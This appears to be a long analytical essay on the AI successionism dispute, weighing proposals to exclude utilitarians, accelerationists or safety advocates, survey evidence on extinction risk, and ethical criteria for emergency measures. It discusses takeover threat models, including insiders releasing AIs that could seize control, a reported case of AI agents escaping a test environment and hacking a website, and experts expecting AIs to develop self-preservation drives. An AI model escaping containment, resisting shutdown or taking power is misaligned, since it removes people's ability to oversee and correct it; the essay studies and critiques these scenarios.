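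That paper discusses a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks says this would leave humans living "in a terrarium", though 0.01% of the Sun's output is some 200,000 times as much light as Earth gets now. Nobody can guarantee such a division, so his better argument is about what utilitarians would prioritize. He thinks they would almost certainly choose a vast number of happy AIs over human survival if they had to pick one.

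In his example of how the choice might arise, voters decide to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians at an AI company see this as locking in the wrong values, so they release AIs that share their ethics and can take over. The employees could do this without wanting anyone to die, as long as they thought the risk was worth taking.

Hendrycks takes the term "insider threat" from security work, where it covers anyone with legitimate access who might misuse it, such as a bank clerk who copies customers' details. He considers utilitarians more dangerous than accelerationists because utilitarianism is more common among the AI industry's leaders and sounds kind.

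Hendrycks wants the US government to block this influence once AI does much more of the development work, because companies will then depend less on particular employees. Utilitarians would lose their say over how companies build AI because of their beliefs and a prediction about what those beliefs might lead them to do. He doesn't explain how officials would identify a utilitarian, or whether blocking influence means dismissal, a change of duties or something else.

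His evidence about individuals is weak. He lists a shared house and two marriages that connect Anthropic's staff to founders of effective altruism, but people who live together often disagree. He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy. Matthew Adelstein, a philosopher who has worked at Forethought, is a better example because he has openly argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs".

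The proposal could also backfire. Hendrycks says effective altruists hold leading alignment positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the government removed them for their ethics, the labs might lose many of the people whose job is to stop AI from killing everyone.

### Replies to Hendrycks

Not every effective altruist took offence. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on an effective altruism forum, called the essay well informed and warned that effective altruists must be ready to answer it, which several readers tried to do.

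One answered that a wish for happy AIs is no reason to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. A misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal and care about nobody's wellbeing, including its own, so a utilitarian needs alignment as much as anyone else. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that any AI would make a worthy successor, but it only partly answers Hendrycks, whose example involves AIs that do have utilitarian values.

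Others said Hendrycks had misjudged the people he was criticizing. One wrote that effective altruists seem almost obsessed with preventing human extinction, and that a utilitarian can easily want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs might feel nothing or might suffer more than they enjoy. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, so his case depends on how they would behave in a dilemma they have never faced.

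A third objection was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions. Slave owners would also have disliked being told to count everyone's interests equally, and they would have been wrong. Hendrycks could answer that a theory that implies humans should go extinct must contain a mistake. Most people would agree, but they would still need some way to tell a sound moral reaction from a prejudice.

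Hendrycks's alternative is Eigenism, a theory in which you care about others according to how closely connected you are to them, so a mother can put her child before a stranger. Critics asked whether it would also let people favour their own sex or race, which Hendrycks denies. They noted that a paper on the theory gives a family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined. An earlier critique, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, considers a person who is being tortured and already has a huge number of copies. Under Eigenism, creating 100,000 more would hardly matter, because the theory divides a fixed amount of concern among the copies.

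If the government may exclude people because their moral theory recommends something appalling in an extreme case, it could also exclude Eigenists because of these odd results.

The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and that this is "an incredibly antisocial attitude". But his remedy was to keep everyone from getting the enormous quantities of chips and energy that the most advanced AI needs. That would stop both successionists and careless optimists, without anyone having to find out who believes what.

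### Elmore's "Berkeley trials"

Hendrycks wanted to act against people for what they might do, whereas Elmore, who had spent April explaining that PauseAI was peaceful, imagined punishing them for harm already done. In her 2026 essay *Holly's basilisk*, she supposes that an AI disaster kills enough people to frighten the world into a pause but leaves most of humanity alive. She asks what would happen to those responsible, and suggests "the Berkeley trials, perhaps".

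The model is Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War. AI developers might argue that no law forbade what they did, but Elmore replies that this defense didn't save the Nuremberg defendants. She also expects developers to plead that "the counterfactual made me do it", which she calls the "Anthropic Defense". They would claim that if their company had held back, China or a less careful competitor would have built the same thing. She compares this with Nazi officers' plea that they were following orders.

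Elmore would deprive people of liberty for their conduct, so a successionist who never built anything would not face the trials she proposes.

But the comparison with Nuremberg is too harsh. The Nazi leaders meant to kill the people they killed, while Elmore's defendants would have been reckless. Their excuses also differ. An officer who obeys an order to shoot prisoners knows they will die because he obeyed. A developer who says a competitor would have built the same system might be right, in which case he would have saved nobody by staying out. That is still a poor excuse if he never tried to get everyone to stop together. Elmore accuses the companies of something close to this, saying they beg for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.

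She hopes that fear of a trial will make developers think again. It might, but it could also give a company a strong reason to hide a near miss. To avoid this, one reader who agreed with her was prepared to see the companies' leaders praised as heroes if they paused in time, and would demand a tribunal only if they carried on until people died.

Gizmodo went further in one respect than Elmore, whose trials would come only after a disaster. In its article on the Altman attack, it asked why the government doesn't arrest executives now for saying that they have built something that could end the world. Such arrests would mostly discourage executives from warning about the danger.

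### Coxon's resignation

In the week that Hendrycks's essay came out, the resignation of another safety researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew far more readers. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post had more than 110 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then backed him publicly, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the odds of that happening within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

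None of this was new to people in the field. Fortune (2026) suggests that the public was more ready to listen because OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The warning spread well beyond technology news. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

Axios pointed out that researchers may use a 10% risk of doom as shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology, but that nobody would board a plane if Boeing's head of safety gave it the same odds of crashing. A passenger deciding whether to board has no reason to care whether the figure comes from crash records or from ignorance. But if it comes from ignorance, more research before take-off might lower it, which is an argument for waiting.

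Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and some readers took it for a marketing stunt. Others took it as a threat. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport welcomed a call by the AI critic Gary Marcus to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and suggested that Congress might act next. "Threatened" is the wrong word, since Hubinger was admitting to a danger and made no demands, but he was doing more than forecasting because his employer was helping to create that danger.

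The boycott would take customers from two companies because of their conduct. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much broader measure, a ban on superintelligence. His ban would be based on risk and apply to everyone, including companies whose staff were horrified by the idea of extinction.

Coxon seems to want a transformed future. According to Torres, he suggested in an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart that people would eventually come to want it too, and Stewart flatly disagreed. Many of the millions of people who had shared Coxon's warning might not want that future.

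### Musk and the bootloader

On 5 October Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader". The post got 5.6 million views, and several well-known readers concluded that he had changed sides. Marcus wrote that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that Musk's mask had come off. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that humans are building a successor species, and asked Marc Andreessen and another X user whether they agreed.

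The post itself is less clear, because it describes what would count as success for a bootloader but not what happens to people afterwards. Musk had used the same image as a warning in 2014, when he said he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. In April 2026 he had told a jury that he thought Larry Page was insane for not minding if AI wiped out humans. He may have changed his mind, or he may believe that AI can fill the galaxy while humans live on.

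The metaphor fits a loss of power better than it fits extinction. A computer keeps its bootloader for the next startup, but the bootloader doesn't control what the computer does once it is running.

Musk's critics attacked him for a disputed belief, but Torres's account of the quarrel includes no demand to exclude him from anything. Torres personally rules out any response to such visions "that goes beyond debate and persuasion". Musk would also be hard to exclude. Druggan had left xAI over opinions much like the one readers now attributed to its founder, but nobody at the company could dismiss Musk.

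### The lawsuit and the midterms

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that they wanted the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models.

The suit would exclude companies from an activity because of their conduct and the risk it creates. It uses beliefs only as evidence. The nonprofits quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, which makes it harder for the companies to say they didn't know. This has the same drawback as arresting executives for speaking up, because a company whose leaders had never mentioned the danger would be harder to sue, even if its models were just as dangerous.

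Leading the Future, the group that Brockman had given $50 million to, tried to keep its opponents from power through the November midterm elections by campaigning against congressional candidates who supported AI regulation. According to Wright, it also backed a bill that would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI was also making a friendlier case to voters. In January, according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lehane had published an "AI populist" agenda that called AI "a basic right". If AI is a right, anyone who restricts it is taking away something that already belongs to people, which is a milder version of Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is murder.

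Groups that wanted more safety rules also backed candidates. Both sides tried to keep people out of Congress because of how those people would vote, with little regard for what they privately thought about humanity's place in the universe.

The Democrats won both houses. In an analysis published that month, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though AI seemed to have decided few races apart from some local contests and ballot measures. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

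## How many people hold these views, and what threat language does

Hendrycks's plan to keep utilitarians from influencing AI companies would be more urgent if many people at those companies would accept human extinction. He relies on Andrew Critch for estimates of how many would.

### Critch's 10% and 5%

According to AI Frontiers, Critch thinks about 10% of people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because AIs would be morally better than us. He thinks about 5% would accept it because AI will be "more fit for survival" and species usually go extinct anyway. If nobody belongs to both groups, the total is about 15%.

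Critch's October 2024 essay was vaguer, putting the share of AI developers who seemed okay with extinction at more than 1% and "maybe as high as 10%", based on his conversations with hundreds of colleagues. So all these figures are one person's impressions, and the two that AI Frontiers quotes add up to more than the essay's 10% maximum.

Critch may be overestimating or underestimating how many people hold these views. He has worked on extinction risk for more than a decade, so people with strong opinions about it may seek him out, and a colleague who is indifferent to human extinction is easier to remember than one who isn't. But others may keep quiet about such views, especially since Michael Druggan left xAI over his posts.

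AI Frontiers also uses the gap between the two figures as evidence that utilitarians are a bigger threat than accelerationists. Both figures are guesses, so the gap is weak evidence. The 10% needn't be utilitarians either, since someone can think AIs would be kinder or more honest than humans without wanting to maximise total wellbeing.

Other descriptions are even vaguer. A Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls accepting humanity's replacement "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Daniel Faggella's remark in New York about "the only room in the country", reported by Vox, suggests he thinks the view is rare too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says ideas about succession have "gradually gained momentum", but the evidence it cites is Sigal Samuel's article about people like Faggella's guests.

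Even a small survey could improve on this. A random sample of 400 AI developers would include about four people who accept extinction if the true share is 1%, and about 40 if it is 10%. Getting honest answers would be harder. One solution is to show half the sample four harmless opinions and the other half the same four plus the sensitive one, then ask everyone only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages shows how common the sensitive opinion is without exposing who holds it. But this method is imprecise, so measuring a share of around 10% would take several thousand developers.

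### Experts who want AGI as fast as possible

The evidence about accelerationists is slightly better. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when we should build AGI. 23% said as fast as possible, 28% said soon but not that fast, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and a tenth of them answered. Those who did may have had stronger opinions than the rest, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Even if the experts were a random sample, the 23% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

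Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. One group thinks future AIs will be tools without goals of their own that we can always switch off, and it tends to want AGI sooner. The other expects advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and it gives safety more priority.

These clusters don't match the three camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rich Sutton both think of advanced AI as an agent rather than a tool, but Yudkowsky wants to ban it and Sutton wants to welcome it. Many of the experts who want AGI as fast as possible probably expect an obedient machine, so they may never have considered being replaced by it.

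In the same survey, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about. The safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.2 for people in industry. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, concern for AI welfare is a poor way to identify successionists, because some of the people most worried about AI share it.

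### Forecasts of extinction

Other surveys measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. In the largest, conducted in 2023, 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question before hearing the speakers.

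In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave estimates ranging from 5% to 95%.

| Who answered | How they came to answer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Accepted an emailed invitation | 5% | 16.2% |
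| Summit attendees, 2026 | Received an invitation to a meeting about existential risk | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard audience | Chose to attend an event about AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The means are higher than the medians in the first two groups because a minority gave very high figures. At the summit, nine of the 59 said 70% or more.

Much of the difference between the groups comes from who attended. People who think AI is harmless rarely spend an evening or a weekend discussing whether it will kill them. One commenter complained that the summit's organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas, and then reported their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, which addresses the objection to the memos but not the one about who was invited.

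The 2023 survey has a similar problem. It invited roughly 20,000 researchers, and about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of its questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others declined for the same reason, the typical researcher's estimate is lower than 5%.

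Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". The worries it lists include misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. One researcher wrote that what people do with much stupider AI was a bigger worry than a rogue superintelligence. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because a researcher could worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

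### Why a forecast doesn't reveal a wish

These percentages don't show whether the people who gave them think the outcome would be bad. Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95% and has spent much of his life trying to prevent it. Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, could give the same number and recommend facing succession with pride. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios, and in October 2026 his readers disagreed about whether he would regret that outcome.

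A low number is no more informative, because it could come from someone who thinks AI will be safe or from someone who expects humans to disappear but doesn't call that a catastrophe. One summit attendee said that a future shaped by humanity's considered preferences would not count as disempowerment, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another made an exception for a future in which we deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of our values.

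These comments give some support to Émile Torres's argument that many safety advocates object only to the wrong kind of replacement. But a few comments from 59 people can't show how common that attitude is, and neither attendee said anyone should die.

The summit survey also found some overlap between the attendees' worries and those of the successionists. When the organisers asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger that people will use AI to seize power permanently. On average, they wanted slightly less effort to go into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Successionists also worry about permanent human rule, but they object to rule by humanity as a whole, while the attendees were worried about rule by a few people.

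### What the public wants

Many Americans are afraid of AI, but the number depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

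Another YouGov survey asked about technology in general and found that 41% of respondents were concerned that it would end the human race. Among people who had worked in the tech industry, the figure was 43%. This is some evidence against the idea that tech workers worry less about extinction than other people do, though few of them train frontier models.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, came closer to asking about replacement. It asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports these results:

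| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

These questions are about who should be in charge, not whether humans should continue to exist. A person might be happy to let an AI run the tax system and still be horrified by human extinction. So the poll doesn't measure how many Americans are successionists, but it makes a successionist majority very unlikely, since most Americans don't want AI in charge even if humans survive.

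The button result can be consistent with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who prefers a slowdown may still press a stop button if the only alternative is continuing at full speed. Stopping AI from "advancing" also sounds as though people could keep their current chatbots. Neither result favors accelerationists or shows that most Americans want a permanent ban.

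### Threat and risk in American documents

How people talk about AI also affects what governments are willing to do. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas studied this in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* by analysing 25 American statements. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

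The contrast between threat language and risk language is clearest in two government documents. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, uses threat language about adversaries, while an executive order by President Biden uses risk language about regulation.

| Share of all labelled passages | Commission report, 2019 | Executive order, 2023 |
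|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also refers to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas think the difference comes mainly from the institutions, since a security commission has a different job from the White House. They noticed that most of the threat documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk documents from Biden's presidency, but they had too few texts to tell how much that mattered.

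People can describe an enormous danger without naming an enemy. Scientists at a series of international dialogues on AI safety warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and recommended research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas put these statements in the risk pattern. They put the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in the threat pattern because it mentions extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. That classification seems doubtful, because the statement names no adversary.

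Ulloa Ruiz and Bas's study is good evidence that both kinds of language exist in influential American documents. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, because the two researchers picked the texts. They conclude that managing risks leads to more cooperation than naming threats. This is plausible, but they argue for it rather than measure it, and they didn't test how readers reacted.

### When the enemy is another country

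Gideon Futerman argues that fear of a rival country can displace fear for humanity. He criticizes *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would arrive soon and wrote that "the United States must win". Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". "Existential" appears seven times, three times to describe a race with China and only once clearly to refer to the danger that AI itself poses to everyone.

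Futerman bases his argument on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to get countries to treat something as a threat to all humanity. The threats ranged from atomic energy in the 1940s to biodiversity loss. A few attempts at least partly succeeded, including the campaigns over the ozone hole and biological weapons. In the failures, the great powers didn't agree that the common danger came first. After the Second World War, for example, proposals for international control of atomic energy gave way to an arms race.

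The same thing could happen with AI. If a pause would make both the United States and China safer, they have a reason to agree on one. But if Americans believe that losing the race would be fatal, a pause looks like surrender to them. The Chinese government can reason the same way, and each country then speeds up in case the other does.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas are less pessimistic, because the steps people take out of fear for their own country sometimes protect everyone. If the American government made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, terrorists would find it harder to steal them too. Countries also began dismantling their biological weapons programmes out of national self-interest, before they negotiated a treaty.

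It is also hard to tell how much the language matters. Countries that already distrust each other will talk about national security, and they would struggle to reach agreements even if they didn't. Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the distrust.

Safety advocates could still face Futerman's problem in US politics. If they persuaded Congress that the main danger was a few successionists, Congress might target those people and ignore a careless company whose staff all cared about humanity.

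### Experiments on political enemies

Political scientists have run experiments on what leads Americans to support breaking the rules against the opposing party or hurting its members. In a 2014 study, Nathan Kalmoe showed a national sample different versions of the same political advertisements, some with mild metaphors of fighting and war. These metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults.

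In 2023, Alia Braley and colleagues reported that Americans were willing to break democratic norms to the extent that they thought the other party would. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, the researchers told people that their opponents were more committed to democracy than they had assumed. The participants then became more committed to democracy themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke its norms.

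In 2022, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found something similar about violence in studies with 4,741 participants. Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how many of their opponents supported violence. A brief correction reduced participants' own support for violence by 34% and their willingness to take part in it by 44%. Both are relative reductions from a low starting level.

Making people like their opponents more didn't have the same effect. In 2022, Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 8,385 participants. All three made people feel warmer towards the other party, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that they reduced support for violence or for undemocratic candidates.

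Together, these results suggest that people's support for harsh measures depends more on what they expect their opponents to do than on how much they dislike them. If so, the claim "successionists are about to release an AI that will take over" may increase that support more than the claim "successionists have horrible values".

These results may not apply to arguments about AI. None of the experiments involved calling anyone an existential threat to humanity. The two that changed people's expectations made opponents seem less dangerous, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when someone makes opponents seem more dangerous. Party politics also differs because most Americans know people who vote for the other party and can compare an accusation with their own experience of those people. Few have met a successionist, so they may be more likely to believe accusations against successionists.

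The corrections also worked because the fears were exaggerated. If an AI developer really would accept human extinction, telling people the truth about him won't reassure them. Telling them how few such developers there are might still help, but nobody has a reliable number.

An average effect is also a poor guide to rare violence. If a message pushed one person in 10,000 towards firebombing a house and affected nobody else, an ordinary survey would find no effect. Kalmoe's result is the most relevant to the attack on Sam Altman's home because it concerns a minority who are already prone to aggression. But he measured stated support for violence, and very few people who express such support ever commit violence.

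Researchers could directly test the effect of threat language in the AI dispute by describing the same successionist engineer to three randomly assigned groups, as "mistaken" to one, "reckless" to another and "an existential threat to humanity" to the third. They could then ask whether his company should dismiss him, whether the government should ban him from AI work, and whether violence against him would be justified. They would need about 1,100 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in support for dismissal from 20% to 25%, and nearly 4,000 in each to detect a rise in support for violence from 2% to 3%.

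## Which of these charges could justify exclusion, and from what

An experiment could show whether calling an engineer an existential threat makes people want him dismissed, but not whether dismissing him would be right. That depends on whether he really endangers anyone and whether a milder measure would deal with the danger.

### Floyd's conditions for emergency measures

Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, sets out when emergency measures are morally permissible in her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*. Her theory of *just securitization* draws on the just war tradition, a centuries-old effort to limit when and how states fight. The theory covers only measures that most reasonable people would normally reject because of the harm they do, so it wouldn't apply to a routine safety inspection.

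Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, lists five conditions for starting such measures:

1. The threat is real. With a high enough probability, it will destroy people, a species, an ecosystem or a social order, or destroy its essential character.
2. The thing under threat is worth protecting. Human beings always qualify, but anything else qualifies only if it serves human needs.
3. The people who act sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting.
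4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm, and the only good that counts is removing the threat.
5. The measures have a better chance of removing the threat than less harmful alternatives do.

Meeting all five makes the measures permissible but not obligatory. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her later book *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd argues that the measures can become a duty only when they are the last resort.

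Whoever carries out the measures must also do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Floyd (2019), in *Just Conduct in Securitization*, a chapter of the earlier book, rules out measures that exceed the threat or target some other issue. The measures must also end once the threat has gone. Floyd's criteria are so strict that she thought history might contain no example that meets them.

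The condition that the threat be real is the hardest to apply. Rataj objects in a master's thesis that it depends on judging other people's abilities and intentions, which are very uncertain. Floyd doesn't require certainty, because she judges measures by the evidence available at the time. But she gives no probability threshold, and estimates of the risk from AI range from almost zero to above 95%.

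The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that frightened officials would stop to consult a list of principles. Floyd replies that British officials had some time to think during Covid, because two weeks passed between asking people with symptoms to stay at home and imposing a legal lockdown. People have had longer to think about AI successors, which they have been arguing about since the 1980s.

### Restraining people who would end other people's freedom

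Floyd's conditions apply to floods and viruses as well as to people. Karl Popper and John Rawls wrote about the narrower problem of what a free society may do about members who would destroy its freedom.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, the intolerant will destroy it. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because the intolerant might refuse to argue and might teach their followers to answer arguments with "their fists or pistols". He wanted a government that tolerates everyone who is willing to tolerate others.

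This passage is only a footnote, but people often cite it to justify banning opinions. Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, objects that Popper was thinking of violence. Mounk would punish people who attack others or try to overthrow the law, but not people who merely hold ugly views. He points out that Americans came to accept interracial marriage without censoring those who condemned it. His rule is sensible, but the footnote does not fully support his reading, since Popper also wrote that any movement preaching intolerance "places itself outside the law".

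In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argued that intolerant people have no right to complain when others restrain them, because a person may only complain about a breach of principles he accepts himself. But others may restrain them only if they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and their free institutions are in danger. Otherwise Rawls would leave the intolerant alone, in the hope that they grow attached to the freedom that protects them. He admitted that this might not work with a group that was very strong at the start or grew very fast, and that philosophy alone couldn't settle what to do then.

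Rawls also held that people should be able to establish the harm by reasoning that everyone accepts, and that the harm should be "reasonably certain or imminent". He contrasted John Locke with Thomas Aquinas. Locke refused to tolerate atheists because he thought nobody could rely on them to keep their word to their fellow citizens. Aquinas defended executing heretics, arguing that corrupting the soul is worse than forging money, which was already a capital crime. Locke was mistaken about a fact, so experience could correct him, but no experience could show Aquinas that heresy leaves the soul unharmed.

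The charges in the AI dispute mix both kinds of claim. Whether a system will escape human control is a question of fact, like Locke's, but whether a universe full of blissful machines would be better than one with people in it is much closer to Aquinas's question.

### Five things a person can be kept out of

The word "exclusion" covers measures of very different severity.

| Exclusion | Example | How to undo it |
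|---|---|---|
| Barring an act | Nobody may train an AI above a certain size | Lift the limit |
| Barring a person from a sensitive job | A lab takes a successionist off the team that trains its models | Give the job back |
| Removing a political voice | A law stops safety advocates from campaigning or standing for office | Restore the right, without the help of the people who lost it |
| Denying any share of future resources | Whoever controls superintelligence leaves one camp with nothing | Take resources back from people who are already using them |
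| Using force | Police jail a saboteur, or an air force bombs a data centre | Release the prisoner, but nobody can revive the dead |

The order is rough, since a week in jail is better than a lifetime with no resources.

Unlike the other four, barring an act can apply to everyone, whatever they believe. A legislature can also do it through ordinary legislation, with debate beforehand and court review afterward. A ban passed this way may not be an emergency measure, and if it isn't, it doesn't have to meet Floyd's conditions.

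### If delay kills

Accelerationists easily meet the condition about what is worth protecting, since they speak for living people. Disease and old age are real threats to those people. It is harder to call safety advocates a threat, because they don't cause these deaths and only delay a machine that might prevent them.

An accelerationist could reply that this distinction doesn't matter to the patient. That would be true if a government were withholding a tested cure. But when the cure depends on a machine that nobody has built, the evidence is too weak to justify treating the people delaying it as an existential threat.

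The condition about sincerity would apply to an investor who talks about patients while thinking about his returns, but not to someone whose mother is ill.

Under Floyd's proportionality rule, only removing the threat counts as a benefit, so accelerationists could count the deaths that AI would prevent but not economic growth or winning a race with China. They would have to weigh those prevented deaths against the deaths to expect if silencing safety advocates made a catastrophe more likely. By the earlier break-even calculation, a small increase in the risk of extinction is enough to cancel a year's gain.

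There are also milder ways to save lives, such as faster clinical trials and an exemption for medical AI. The accelerationists' best answer is that these would save few people without better general-purpose models. That is a real argument against a long pause, and they can put it to voters, but it gives them no reason to keep safety advocates out of jobs or politics. Nearly all safety advocates argue and vote like anyone else, so Popper and Rawls would not exclude them either.

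The charge could justify limits on certain acts. For example, a law could stop a regulator from delaying a tested treatment past a fixed date without evidence of danger.

### If replacement is omnicide

Safety advocates have a stronger case that the threat they describe is real. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, 2025) says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10% and has also said he thinks the risk is more than 50%. The median AI researcher's estimate is 5%, which is still a serious risk to everyone alive.

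Amodei complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people who worried about AI called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These positions are compatible, because a 10% risk could justify a limit on training without justifying an airstrike.

However, building the machine is dangerous whatever its builders believe about the universe. Excluding only successionists would still let careless optimists build it, so a limit that applies to everyone, such as the one David Krueger proposed on chips and energy, would work better.

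Hendrycks answers in AI Frontiers that some people inside AI companies might deliberately release a system that could take over. Someone determined to do that could get around a limit, which is the best argument for barring a person from a job. But a lab has other ways to stop an insider. Paul Roe, one of Floyd's critics, notes that a town with a burglary problem can jail the burglars, give disaffected young people the skills to find decent work, or fit alarms. Similarly, a lab could dismiss its successionists, try to change their minds, or require two people to approve any release. The two-person rule would also stop spies and people acting under blackmail, so a lab should try it first.

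The sincerity condition also applies here. A company that first raises concerns about successionists at a competitor a week before the government awards a large contract probably has another motive.

Popper and Rawls would treat arguing for humanity's replacement differently from sabotage. Shiller published an argument for replacing humanity and invited people to answer it, which is what Popper hoped people with dangerous ideas would do. An employee who secretly released an AI because voters had chosen to keep humans in charge would be overriding the voters' decision. By Rawls's standard, he would have no right to complain if he were fired or imprisoned.

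### If human control is a catastrophe

Successionists fail Floyd's test because she holds that only human beings are valuable in themselves. On her view, even a whole species qualifies for protection only by contributing to human needs, and the same would presumably apply to conscious AIs. Successionists would call this speciesism, and they would have a point, because if an AI can suffer, its suffering matters even if the AI is no use to us. A test for judging between the camps shouldn't settle their main disagreement by definition.

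If the condition covered any being that can suffer, one of the successionists' complaints could meet it. If humans owned billions of conscious AIs and kept them miserable, the owners would be a threat to those AIs. But choosing not to build such minds would endanger nobody, because a mind that never exists has no survival to threaten.

A successionist could answer with Shiller's comparison to climate change, which suggests that we can wrong the future without harming anyone in particular. That might be a good reason to create better minds one day, but it is a poor one for emergency measures, because nearly all of the galaxy's resources will still be there in a century.

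Even the complaint about miserable AIs would mainly justify banning certain acts. Courts in many countries can ban people who have been cruel to animals from keeping them, and a law could ban companies from creating or running AIs that suffer. A successionist might reply that human lawmakers would never pass such a law if they profited from the suffering. This worry is serious, since slave owners fought abolition for the same reason, and it could justify campaigning or even civil disobedience on the AIs' behalf. But giving AIs permanent power over everyone would go far beyond ending their suffering, and Floyd's rules on conduct forbid measures that exceed the threat.

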